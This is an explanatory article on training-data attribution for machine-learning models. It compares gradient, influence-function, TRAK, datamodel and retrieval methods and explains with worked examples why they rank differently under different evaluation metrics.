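# Why training-data attribution methods rank differently under different evaluation metrics

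## What do attribution methods compute, and how are they scored?

Training-data attribution scores each example in a model's training set by its contribution to something the trained model does. It grew out of robust statistics, where analysts used influence functions to find the data points that most affected a fitted regression. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) dates its arrival in deep learning to 2017, when Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied influence functions to neural networks. Developers now use attribution scores to find mislabelled or poisoned examples, to choose training data, and to trace a language model's statement to the documents behind it. The many competing methods often rank the same examples differently, and which method performs best depends on the test researchers use to compare them.

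Take a toy language model that has learned from four sentences:

1. Carleton College, founded in 1866, stands in Northfield, Minnesota, USA.
2. Grinnell College, Oberlin College and Reed College are located in the USA.
3. Carleton College is located in Canada.
4. Bread rises faster in a warm kitchen.

Given the opening "Carleton College is located in", the model continues with "the USA". The input and output together form the query, which is the behaviour whose origin someone wants to find. An attribution method gives each of the four sentences a score. The score is large and positive if the sentence supports the answer, near zero if it is irrelevant, and negative if it works against the answer. Sentence 4 should score about zero, and sentence 3 presumably below zero. It is less obvious which of the first two should score higher. Sentence 1 states the fact, but the model's answer may come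 mostly from sentence 2, which ties colleges to the USA without mentioning Carleton.

The notation here is close to that of *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023). The training set is $S=\{z_1,\dots,z_n\}$ and the query is $q$. The model's parameters, its millions or billions of adjustable numbers, are $\theta$, and $\theta^*(S)$ denotes the values that training on $S$ produces (plain $\theta^*$ where the training set is clear). The loss $L(z;\theta)$ is high when the model gives a low probability to the text or label in $z$, and training lowers it. The behaviour measure $f(q;\theta)$ is a single number that describes what the model does on the query. It may be the negative of the loss, a logit (the raw score an answer has before the model turns scores into probabilities), or a margin, which compares the answer with its rivals. *TRAK* uses $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability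 of the correct answer. A higher $f$ means a stronger tendency to give the query's output. The score that a method gives to example $z_i$ is $\tau_i(q)$.

### Word overlap and hidden states

Lexical retrieval uses nothing from the model. Its standard algorithm, BM25, comes from search engines and ranks documents by their weighted word overlap with the query:

$$\tau_i(q)=\sum_{t\in q} w(t)\,\frac{c(t,z_i)\,(k_1+1)}{c(t,z_i)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|z_i|/\ell\right)}$$

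Here $c(t,z_i)$ counts how often word $t$ occurs in the document, and the weight $w(t)$ is larger for words that few documents contain. The fraction levels off as a word repeats, so a tenth repetition adds very little. The ratio of the document's length $|z_i|$ to the average length $\ell$ lowers the scores of long documents. The user sets the constants $k_1$ and $b$. In the toy case, sentence 3, which is false, shares five of the query's seven words, and sentence 1, which is true, shares four, so BM25 ranks sentence 3 higher.

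Representation similarity looks inside the model, though only at how it encodes the texts. A neural network works in layers, and each layer hands the next a list of numbers, its hidden state. If $h(z)$ is the hidden state for text $z$, the score is the cosine between two such lists:

$$\tau_i(q)=\frac{h(q)\cdot h(z_i)}{\|h(q)\|\,\|h(z_i)\|}$$

The dot means "multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the products", and the double bars give a list's length. The cosine is 1 when two lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, takes $h$ from the last layer at the last token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). A variant, RDS+, takes a weighted average over all tokens. Other researchers use a separate embedding model, a network trained to place texts of similar meaning close together.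 *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) uses one called Gecko. With a separate embedding model, as with BM25, the ranking does not depend on the model under study.

### Gradients

The gradient $\nabla L(z;\theta)$ is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss on $z$ rises as that parameter rises. One plain training step on $z_i$ moves every parameter a little way against its entry, so that $\theta$ becomes $\theta-\eta\nabla L(z_i;\theta)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number. The same step also shifts the loss on the query, by roughly $-\eta\,\nabla L(q;\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z_i;\theta)$. If the product of the two gradients is positive, then learning $z_i$ makes the query's output more probable. That product is the simplest gradient-similarity score, and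 papers usually label it Grad-Dot:

$$\tau_i(q)=\nabla L(q;\theta^*)\cdot\nabla L(z_i;\theta^*)$$

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the score to any behaviour measure $f$ by replacing the query's loss gradient with the gradient of $f$, and includes the remainder that the approximation leaves out. In the toy case, a step on sentence 3 makes "Canada" more likely and "the USA" less likely after "Carleton College is located in", so its product with the query should be negative, which word overlap cannot show.

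Plain dot products have a known weakness. Some examples, long documents above all, have very large gradients and turn up near the top for query after query, whatever the query is about. The cosine version (Grad-Cos or Grad-Sim) divides by both lengths:

$$\tau_i(q)=\frac{\nabla L(q;\theta^*)\cdot\nabla L(z_i;\theta^*)}{\|\nabla L(q;\theta^*)\|\,\|\nabla L(z_i;\theta^*)\|}$$

Chang and colleagues found this small change essential for gradient methods on a full pretraining corpus.

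Both scores use the finished model, and there lies another difficulty. An example that the model learned early may have almost no gradient left by the end of training. TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, therefore adds up gradient products over checkpoints, copies of the parameters that developers save during training:

$$\tau_i(q)=\sum_{t}\eta_t\,\nabla L(q;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z_i;\theta_t)$$

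The weight $\eta_t$ is the learning rate in force around checkpoint $t$. With a single checkpoint TracIn reduces to Grad-Dot.

### Curvature

A gradient product describes one extra training step, whereas retraining means running the whole training procedure again on a changed training set. During retraining, the other examples' gradients counteract the change until the parameters settle at a new minimum of the total loss. How far the minimum moves depends on curvature, which is described by the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its entry for parameters $j$ and $k$ gives the rate at which the slope along $j$ changes as $k$ moves. A gradient of a given size shifts the minimum only slightly in a direction where the loss curves steeply, but much further in a flat direction. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ corrects for curvature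 in all directions at once.

Influence functions follow from that idea in a few steps, which Deng and colleagues lay out in their survey. Add a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ on example $z_i$ to the average training loss, and let $\theta_\varepsilon$ be the new minimum. As $\varepsilon$ leaves zero, the minimum moves at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i;\theta^*)$$

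Each example already has weight $1/n$ in the average, so deleting $z_i$ is the same as setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$. The parameters then move by about $\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i;\theta^*)$, and the chain rule turns this into a rise in the query's loss. Dropping the constant $1/n$ leaves the score:

$$\tau_i(q)=\nabla L(q;\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta^*)$$

Published versions of the formula differ in sign, depending on whether they describe the effect of adding an example or removing it. The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped with one minimum and that training has reached it. Large neural networks generally meet neither condition. A common remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal so that it has a usable inverse.

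The other obstacle is the Hessian's size. For a model with a billion parameters it has $10^{18}$ entries, so practical second-order methods approximate it. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) starts from the Gauss–Newton matrix, which approximates the Hessian and never has negative curvature. It treats each layer separately and assumes that the layer's incoming activations are uncorrelated with the gradients on its output side. The layer's curvature matrix then factors into two smaller ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices with a million entries each replace one with a trillion.

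TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, takes a different shortcut. It replaces the network by a linear approximation around its trained parameters, which turns the problem into logistic regression, a classical model for which good attribution formulas already existed. Then it compresses each gradient with a random projection: multiplying by a random matrix shortens the list from millions of entries to a few thousand while nearly preserving dot products. If $\phi(q)$ and $\phi_i$ are the compressed gradients of $f$ for the query and for $z_i$, and $\Phi$ is the matrix that stacks all the $\phi_i$, the score from one model is

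$$\tau_i(q)=\phi(q)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

The middle term takes the place of the inverse Hessian. The factor $1-p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer on $z_i$, lowers the scores of examples the model already gets right with confidence. TRAK averages these terms over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, then sets small scores to zero.

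As Chang and colleagues point out, most of the gradient methods compute some version of $\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$ and differ in what they use for $H$. Grad-Dot uses no correction. LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, rescales each parameter by the typical size of its gradient, which amounts to keeping only the Hessian's diagonal, and then takes a cosine similarity. Chang and colleagues' own method, TrackStar, combines the same parts: rescaling, random projection, a curvature matrix estimated partly from the test queries, and a final cosine similarity. The compressed gradients alone took up 87 terabytes for the 365 million passages in their web corpus.

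### Datamodels

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues took the direct route in 2022 and learned the effect of training data from retrained models. A datamodel starts from many random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set. The researcher trains a model on each and records its behaviour on the query. A linear regression then predicts that behaviour from the membership list $\mathbf 1_{S_j}$, which has a 1 for every example in the subset and a 0 for every other:

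$$\tau(q)=\arg\min_{\beta\in\mathbb R^n}\ \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\beta^{\top}\mathbf 1_{S_j}-f(q;\theta^*(S_j))\right)^2+\lambda\|\beta\|_1$$

The fitted coefficient $\beta_i$ is the score of $z_i$, and the penalty with weight $\lambda$ drives most coefficients to zero. The score doesn't use gradients with respect to the model's parameters. According to Park and colleagues, accurate estimates require tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts attribution techniques into perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. It classifies datamodels as linear approximations, but notes that the method also uses perturbation because it varies the training data to get the points for its regression.

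### Tests that change the training

The oldest yardstick is the leave-one-out effect, the change in behaviour when one example disappears and someone retrains the model:

$$\Delta_i(q)=f(q;\theta^*(S))-f(q;\theta^*(S\setminus\{z_i\}))$$

Statisticians call this an estimand, the exact quantity being estimated, and influence functions approximate it. Leave-one-out correlation is the Pearson (linear) correlation between the scores $\tau_i(q)$ and the true effects $\Delta_i(q)$. Computing it requires one training run per example. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) had to train 5,000 models for each of two small architectures to offer this metric on a set of 5,000 images of handwritten digits in *dattri*, an open-source library of attribution methods and benchmarks.

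The linear datamodeling score (LDS) of Park and colleagues removes data in bulk. One draws $m$ random subsets, each with $\alpha n$ of the $n$ examples for some fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and trains on each. The method under test has to predict the results by simple addition: its forecast for subset $S_j$ is the sum of its scores for the examples in $S_j$. The LDS is the Spearman correlation $\rho$ between forecasts and outcomes, which compares only their order:

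$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau,q)=\rho\left(\{f(q;\theta^*(S_j))\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{i:\,z_i\in S_j}\tau_i(q)\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\right)$$

Suppose a method gives the four toy sentences the scores 0.5, 0.2, −0.4 and 0. Adding the scores in each half-size subset gives forecasts of 0.7 for {1,2}, 0.2 for {2,4}, 0.1 for {1,3} and −0.4 for {3,4}. If the four retrained models' probabilities for "the USA" fall in the same order as these forecasts, the LDS is 1. If the two middle models swap places, it falls to 0.8. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each with half the data, trained five models per subset to average out variation from the random seed, and took the mean LDS over 2,000 queries. Datamodels have a natural advantage on this metric because their regression fits nearly the same relation that the LDS measures.

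In a removal test the method itself picks what goes. With $T_k(q)$ for its $k$ highest-scoring examples, the result is

$$R_k(q)=f(q;\theta^*(S))-f(q;\theta^*(S\setminus T_k(q)))$$

A method scores better when the drop is larger, provided it exceeds the drop after removing $k$ random examples. The behaviour measure can be something users would notice, such as accuracy on a set of facts or the rate of unsafe replies. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares deletion with two alternatives, upweighting the selected examples and rewriting their responses.

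None of these tests is affordable for the pretraining of a large language model, where even one run is expensive. Chang and colleagues therefore devised the tail-patch score, which adds training at the end and takes nothing away. They start from the final model, keep the settings of pretraining, take a single training step on one retrieved example, and record how much the probability of the query's output changes. Then they go back to the final model and repeat this for each of the top ten examples. If $p(q;\theta)$ is the probability of the output and $\theta^{+}_i$ the parameters after the step on $z_i$, then

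$$\mathrm{TP}(q)=\frac1k\sum_{i:\,z_i\in T_k(q)}\left[p(q;\theta^{+}_i)-p(q;\theta^*)\right],\qquad k=10$$

and the reported figure is the mean over all queries.

### Tests against labels

The remaining metrics require no retraining, because someone has marked the right answers in advance. In fact tracing, the right answers are the training documents that state the fact the model has produced. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) looks up the position of the first correct document in each ranking and averages one over that position:

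$$\mathrm{MRR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}(q)}$$

where $Q$ is the set of queries. First correct documents at positions 1, 2 and 10 give an MRR of about 0.53. The measure is steep at the top and nearly flat further down, so a method gains a lot by moving a document from second place to first and almost nothing by moving it from fiftieth to twentieth.

Recall@k has two common definitions. Chang and colleagues define Recall@10 as the share of facts with at least one supporting passage in the top ten. The other definition is the share of all supporting documents that appear in the top k. Jiao and colleagues' figure must be closer to the second, because they report a Recall@50 of 0.305 for BM25 alongside an MRR of 0.771. Under Chang's definition, that recall would mean that about 70% of queries had no correct document in the top fifty, and the MRR could not exceed about 0.32.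 Recall figures from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

The labels also contain errors. Chang and colleagues search 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, in which a fact has 2.5 supporting sentences on average. These sentences were annotated automatically, with some noise. Their web corpus had no annotations, so they used a second language model to judge whether a passage supports the fact. A manual check of 100 accepted and 100 rejected passages found 13% false positives and 11% false negatives.

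A different set of labels marks bad training examples, such as toxic dialogues or images with the wrong class. The usual metric is the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). At each depth in the ranking, the curve plots precision (the share of examples so far that are bad) against recall (the share of all bad examples found so far). A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of bad examples in the data. A score of 0.2 is therefore no better than chance when a fifth of the labels are wrong, but well above chance when one example in a hundred is toxic. Some papers instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC), for which chance is always 0.5.

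Researchers rank the training examples in more than one way. Jiao and colleagues take a few dozen known unsafe examples as queries, average each training example's scores over them, and treat the examples with the highest averages as suspect. Li and colleagues start from images with verified labels and look for the training examples that most harm the model's performance on those images. In *dattri*, every training example serves as its own query, since a mislabelled example tends to have an unusually strong effect on its own prediction. Gradient cosine can't be used this way because the cosine of a gradient with itself is always 1, so every example would get the same score.

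### Which family tends to win which test

The table below shows a rough pattern in published comparisons, which still needs to be explained and tested. Several entries rest on one or two benchmarks. Results differ between the two rows on bad examples. Representation similarity performs best on unsafe text, but on mislabelled images Li and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 0.216 for it, compared with 0.198 for a random ranking.

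| Metric | Families that tend to lead | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out correlation | Influence functions and TRAK on linear models; nothing works well on neural networks | Deng and colleagues, *dattri* |
| LDS | Datamodels, with TRAK close behind at far lower cost | Park and colleagues |
| Removal test | TRAK; gradient cosine and LESS | Park and colleagues; Jiao and colleagues |
| Tail-patch score | TrackStar, a little ahead of simpler gradient cosines | Chang and colleagues |
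| MRR and Recall@k | BM25 and text embeddings; gradient methods once the benchmark breaks the word overlap | Chang and colleagues; Jiao and colleagues |
| AUPRC, unsafe text | Representation similarity, with LESS ahead on one of three models | Jiao and colleagues |
| AUPRC, wrong labels | TracIn and influence functions, depending on the behaviour measure | Li and colleagues |

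## Which "what if" question does each metric ask?

The metrics in that table measure different quantities, so a method can lead on one and trail on another without any test being faulty. An attribution score answers a "what if" question about training: what would the model do if this example were gone, or counted double, or came up once more? Each version of the question can have its own correct answer. Li and colleagues turn that observation into a framework. On their account an example has no influence in itself, only an influence relative to three choices:

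- the behaviour measure $B$, which is the number $f$ of the formulas above;
- the intervention $\mathcal P$, the change someone makes to the example, such as deleting it or giving it more weight;
- the training process $\mathcal T$, the procedure that turns the changed data into a changed model, such as retraining from scratch or taking one more step.

Let $\theta_i^{\mathrm{cf}}$ be the parameters that result from the intervention on example $z_i$ ("cf" stands for counterfactual). The influence of $z_i$ on query $q$ is then

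$$I_{(B,\mathcal P,\mathcal T)}(q,i)=\mathbb E\left[B(q;\theta_i^{\mathrm{cf}})-B(q;\theta^*)\right]$$

The average $\mathbb E$ is over the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. A positive value means the intervention strengthens the behaviour. Deleting a helpful example weakens the behaviour, so for deletion we reverse the sign so that a high score means the example supports it.

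The formula defines an estimand and separates two reasons why methods disagree. If two methods share all three choices and still rank the examples differently, at least one contains approximation error, though we can't tell which from the disagreement alone. If their choices differ, which Li and colleagues call a specification mismatch, both rankings may be exactly right. The researchers therefore advise comparing a method only with a reference that makes the same three choices.

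### The questions behind the methods

Li and colleagues describe five families of methods in these terms:

| Method | Behaviour measure | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | Output of a linear layer on the query | Add an artificial loss for the example | One step |
| Gradient similarity | Query loss | Add weight to the example | One step |
| TracIn and other trajectory methods | Query loss | Add weight to the example | Steps summed over the training run |
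| Influence functions | Query loss | Add an infinitesimal weight | Re-optimise near the current minimum |
| Leave-one-out | Any behaviour on the query | Remove the example | Retrain |

Gradient similarity and influence functions use the same behaviour measure and nearly the same intervention, but they assume different training processes. Li and colleagues write the parameters' initial response to extra weight on $z_i$ as $-\mathcal R\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta^*)$, where the matrix $\mathcal R$ depends on the training process. For one plain gradient step, $\mathcal R$ is the learning rate times the identity matrix; for re-optimisation to a new minimum, it is the inverse Hessian. Grad-Dot's lack of a curvature term is therefore an omission only when the goal is to predict the effect of retraining.

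Representation similarity involves no training, so Li and colleagues fit it into the table by constructing a training step that produces it. They freeze the network's features $h(z)$ and put one linear layer with weights $w$ on top, so that the output on the query is $w\cdot h(q)$. They then take one gradient step, with learning rate $\eta$, on the artificial loss $-w\cdot h(z_i)$, which falls as the output on $z_i$ rises. The step adds $\eta\,h(z_i)$ to $w$ and raises the query's output by exactly $\eta\,h(q)\cdot h(z_i)$, which is the similarity score times a constant. The algebra is right, but nobody trains a model like this, and the artificial loss ignores labels, so a photo of a cat gets the same score whether it is labeled "cat" or "dog".

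The choice of behaviour measure $B$ matters less when the two measures being compared always rise and fall together. Li and colleagues prove that a strictly increasing transformation of $B$ leaves the exact ranking of single examples unchanged, so the probability of an answer and its logarithm give the same order for one fixed training run. The answer's margin over its strongest rival can give a different order.

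All of these measures are internal numbers that a language model's users never see. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, suggest comparing the model's answers instead. Suppose a model says the moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometres. Under their proposal, a source contributed to that answer if a model retrained without it would say "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if it would say "3,475,000 metres", which means the same as the original answer. A loss-based measure could show a large change in both cases.

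*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) replaces the loss with uncertainty. It scores a set of examples by how much removing the set increases uncertainty in the prediction on the query. The score for a single example has no sign, so the false sentence about Carleton College and Canada could score as high as a true one.

### From methods to metrics

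Li and colleagues use their three choices to classify methods, but the choices can also describe metrics. That extension, including the last column of the table below, is not something they propose.

| Metric | Intervention | Training process | What counts as the result | Methods that approximate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out correlation | Remove one example | Retrain | Change in behaviour | Influence functions |
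| LDS | Remove a random share of the data | Retrain | Order of the behaviour across subsets | Datamodels, with TRAK as a cheaper substitute |
| Removal test | Remove a chosen group | Retrain | Drop in behaviour | Methods that score whole groups |
| Tail-patch score | Add one retrieved example | One step from the finished model | Rise in the output's probability | Gradient similarity |
| Fact tracing | None | None | A human judgement that the text supports the claim | Lexical retrieval and text embeddings |
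| Finding bad examples | None | None | A record of which examples are corrupt | Anything that separates corrupt from clean examples |

Two training runs on identical data can produce different models, and this randomness can outweigh the effect of one example. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) therefore defines leave-one-out, the simplest row, as an average over training runs. Causal-inference researchers call this the average treatment effect of removing the example. As Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) point out about their own method in *Datamodels*, the averaged result describes a training procedure, not one specific model. Someone who asks why a particular model produced a sentence therefore gets an answer about how models trained the same way typically behave.

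LDS and the removal test both delete many examples and retrain, but they use the scores differently. LDS adds up the scores of every example in a subset, so one extreme score can ruin the forecast, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* notes. The removal test depends only on which examples rank highest. Ilyas and colleagues introduced a variant, the brittleness test, which counts how many top-ranked examples it takes to flip the model's prediction when they are removed. For half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they could make the model misclassify the image by removing fewer than 200 of the 50,000 training images.

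Leave-one-out correlation and LDS are not tied to a particular application, but each fixes an intervention on the training data, and an application may need a different one. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) is therefore only partly right to call them "application-agnostic", in contrast to tests such as finding noisy labels or selecting data. For example, a publisher that wants to know how much one author's books contributed to a model needs the effect of removing all of those books together. The effects of removing random halves of the corpus or single books are of little use for this.

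The effect of a group of training examples can't in general be calculated from the effects of its members. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) derives the gap between the two and shows that it can grow exponentially with the size of the group. Suppose a model answers correctly only if its training set contains more than half of 20 related documents, and each document is kept with probability 0.9. One document makes a difference only when exactly ten of the other 19 are present, so its average effect is about 0.00003. But removing any ten documents leaves at most ten, so the model always fails. The total effect is close to 1, about 3,000 times the sum of the ten separate effects.

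Finding the most damaging group of a given size would mean searching every combination. Tailor and colleagues explain that most methods avoid this by adding up individual scores, so the best group is the top of the list. This shortcut ignores interactions between examples, and they warn that it over-counts near-duplicates. That is a fault when choosing a small training set, which gains little from ten copies of one page, but not when removing a fact from a model, which requires finding all ten.

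The tail-patch score measures a model's sensitivity to an example rather than the example's contribution to the model. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction. Measuring contribution means running the training again, which someone who has only the finished parameters can't do. They can train the model further and see how it responds. The two quantities may differ a lot for a fact that the model learned long ago and now predicts with confidence. The documents it learned the fact from contributed a great deal, but one more training step on any of them may change almost nothing.

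Fact tracing involves no counterfactual. Worledge and colleagues separate contributive attribution, which compares the model with one trained without the source, from corroborative attribution, which checks whether a source supports a claim. Support can mean an exact match, a valid paraphrase or entailment, where the claim follows from the text. The corroborating sources stay the same if a different model produces the same answer, and they can include documents that no model trained on. Worledge and colleagues describe fact tracing as a search for corroborating sources with contributive methods, so the scores estimate the effect of training on a source, while the labels record whether the source supports the claim. The labels also require a claim that some passage could support. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) rejects retrieval and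 entailment metrics for open-ended writing, because a generated paragraph may combine facts, style and structure that no single document contains.

Tests that look for bad examples also score methods without retraining the model. Jiao and colleagues mix fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations and check how high a method ranks the unsafe ones. Models trained on the mixture did behave less safely than models trained on the harmless conversations alone, which shows that the unsafe examples have an effect as a group. But a highly ranked unsafe example counts as a hit even if the model would have behaved no better without it.

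Researchers disagree about which kind of test should be used to judge attribution methods. Park and colleagues argue that a method is useful insofar as it predicts what would happen under a different training set, and they worry that scores on tasks like finding wrong labels depend too much on the details of the task. Jiao and colleagues object that leave-one-out and related tests are not enough to judge how well a method serves a particular application. Both can be right, since predicting the results of retraining and finding unsafe examples are different tasks.

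### Two copies of one fact

A small example shows how far apart the correct answers can lie. Documents A and A′ both state a fact. Document B only makes the answer more plausible in general, as the sentence about Grinnell, Oberlin and Reed did for Carleton. Let $a$, $a'$ and $b$ be 1 for a document in the training set and 0 for one outside it, and suppose that the retrained model's behaviour on the query, on a logit-like scale, is

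$$f=0.8\,\max(a,a')+0.3\,b$$

With all three documents, $f=1.1$. Removing only A or only A′ leaves $f$ unchanged because the other is still there, while removing B lowers it by 0.3. The exact leave-one-out effects of A, A′ and B are therefore 0, 0 and 0.3, so B ranks first even though it never mentions the fact.

Now keep each document independently with probability $p$, as Saunshi and colleagues do in their analysis. (LDS draws subsets of a fixed size, but in a large corpus the difference is negligible for three documents.) They prove that the best linear datamodel, without a sparsity penalty, gives each example its average effect over the random subsets. Document A matters only when A′ is absent, which happens with probability $1-p$, so its weight is $0.8(1-p)$. The weight of B is always 0.3. The two are equal when

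$$0.8\,(1-p)=0.3,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p=0.625$$

A datamodel fitted on random halves of the training set gives A a weight of 0.4 and ranks it above B, but one fitted on random 90% subsets gives A a weight of 0.08 and ranks it below B. As the sampled fraction $p$ approaches 1, A's weight falls to its leave-one-out value of zero. The usual penalty on datamodel weights sharpens the contrast because, with independent sampling, it moves every weight towards zero by the same amount. At $p=0.9$, a penalty just strong enough to subtract 0.08 reduces the weights of A and A′ to zero and leaves B with 0.22.

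The next table shows four ways of scoring the documents A, A′ and B, with the results of three tests. The first marks the documents that state the fact, and the second ranks the documents in the same order as their leave-one-out effects. The two middle columns show the Pearson correlation between the summed scores and the model's output over all possible subsets.

| Scores for (A, A′, B) | Correlation, $p=0.5$ | Correlation, $p=0.9$ | Cost of removing the top two |
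|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0), states the fact | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.8 |
| (0, 0, 1), leave-one-out | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.3), datamodel for $p=0.5$ | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| (0.08, 0.08, 0.3), datamodel for $p=0.9$ | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.3 |

At $p=0.5$, the first scoring's forecast is $a+a'$, which has variance 0.5. The output $f$ has variance $0.64\times0.1875+0.09\times0.25=0.1425$, and its covariance with the forecast is $2\times0.4\times0.25=0.2$. Their correlation is therefore $0.2/\sqrt{0.5\times0.1425}\approx0.75$.

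At $p=0.5$, the scores that mark the fact reach 0.75 and the leave-one-out scores reach 0.40. At $p=0.9$, the order reverses, with values of 0.28 and 0.75. The two are equal at about $p=0.73$. LDS itself uses rank correlation, which shows the same reversal, from 0.65 against 0.57 at $p=0.5$ to 0.08 against 0.94 at $p=0.9$. Each datamodel has the highest value in the column for the subset size it was fitted on, but not in the other column. Even the highest values are below 1, because no sum of separate scores can express "A or A′".

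The result of a removal test depends partly on $k$, the number of top-ranked documents removed, so a test published at a single $k$ partly reflects that choice. Removing the top two documents causes a loss of 0.8 under the first scoring, where they are the two copies of the fact, and 0.3 under the second, where they are B and one copy. Removing only the top document reverses the order, with no loss under the first scoring and a loss of 0.3 under the second.

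Here too, the correlation depends on well-scaled scores. Adding an irrelevant fourth document with a score of −5 to the three scored (1, 1, 0) lowers the correlation at $p=0.5$ from 0.75 to 0.20. The removal test's result stays at 0.8 because the test still removes A and A′.

Metrics based on labels fix in advance which documents should rank highest. Fact tracing labels A and A′ as correct and B as wrong, so the first scoring has a reciprocal rank of 1 and the second 0.5. If A and A′ were poisoned documents and the task were to find them, a perfect leave-one-out method would rank both of them last, the worst possible result. Every number in the example is exact, so estimation error causes none of these reversals.

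In real training, a second copy of a fact usually adds something. Suppose one copy adds 0.6 and both together add 0.8. The leave-one-out effect of A is then 0.2, still below B's 0.3, and the datamodel weights cross at $p=0.75$. The ranking reverses as long as the first copy adds more than B and the second adds less. Zhang and colleagues consider identical scores for duplicates a limitation of leave-one-out and influence functions. Identical scores are reasonable for A and A′, which play identical roles, but when the second copy adds nothing, both leave-one-out scores are zero, so they don't help trace the fact to its source.

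Ilyas and colleagues describe the same effect for photographs. If a training set has many pictures of planes against a blue sky, a model trained on most of the data will recognise another such plane whichever pictures are missing. A datamodel fitted on large subsets may therefore give each picture almost no weight, even though together they matter a great deal. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out the whole group, which reveals its effect. An unusual image that depends on two or three training pictures needs larger subsets, because small ones omit those pictures too often to single them out. Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels on subsets of 10% to 75% of the data, and the smaller subsets brought out larger groups of related images.

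How much this matters in practice depends on how quickly the weights change with $p$. Saunshi and colleagues expect a trained network to change little when its training set grows by 20%, say from half the data to 60%. In the example, that step lowers A's weight only from 0.4 to 0.32, so A stays ahead of B. Moving from LDS on random halves to leave-one-out changes $p$ much more.

### Does a metric favour methods that estimate its own quantity?

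Datamodels do well on LDS by construction, because they are fit to predict how a model's output changes with the training subset, which is what LDS tests. Park and colleagues call them an "oracle" for the metric. In the example, however, they do well only at the subset size they were fit on.

Wei and colleagues provide the most direct experimental evidence. They took trained models, including small networks for four tabular datasets, an image classifier and a text classifier, and trained each one further with the loss of a single training example subtracted. They averaged the result over 100 random orderings of the data and repeated this for 50 or 100 examples per dataset. Then they compared the measured effects with the scores of eight gradient-based methods. After a little further training, Grad-Dot was among the closest matches. Its advantage faded as training went on, as one would expect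 of a formula for a single step. The influence functions computed with iterative solvers held steady or improved, but they never matched the simpler methods' best results. TRAK, limited to a single model, did badly.

Influence functions and TRAK usually score higher than Grad-Dot under retraining metrics. Wei and colleagues attribute TRAK's poor results partly to the different metric and partly to the restriction to one model, since TRAK improves greatly when it averages over several. Agreement was much lower for the image and text models, and they concede that the methods may not approximate further training at all in those cases. The experiment therefore supports a link between metric and method for small tabular models, but only suggests one for larger networks.

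The method that naturally matches a metric does not always score best on it. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Grad-Dot generally beat the cosine version, as expected from the one-step derivation. Chang and colleagues' tail-patch test also takes a single step, but they needed the cosine version. The size of the pool is a likely reason. Wei and colleagues scored at most 100 randomly chosen examples, while Chang and colleagues picked ten from millions and were far more likely to encounter the oversized gradients that the cosine corrects for. TrackStar's rescaling also mirrors what the optimiser did in pretraining, which brings the score closer to the step that the tail-patch test takes.

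Metrics based on different "what if" questions can still rank methods similarly. *LoRIF* (2026) compared LDS with a version of the tail-patch score that takes one training step on all the retrieved examples together, and found a strong linear relation between the two across all attribution methods except representation similarity. It recommends the tail-patch score for models that are too large to retrain. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* also checks the tail-patch score against full retraining, which it treats as the true definition of influence. It reports that the score, which requires less compute, is consistent with retraining.

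These results limit how much of the conflict in published rankings could come from the choice between adding a step and retraining. But they describe each method's average performance. Two metrics can agree on which method is better over thousands of queries and still disagree about whether A or B matters more for a particular answer.

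## Why does keyword search find the stated fact but miss what moved the model?

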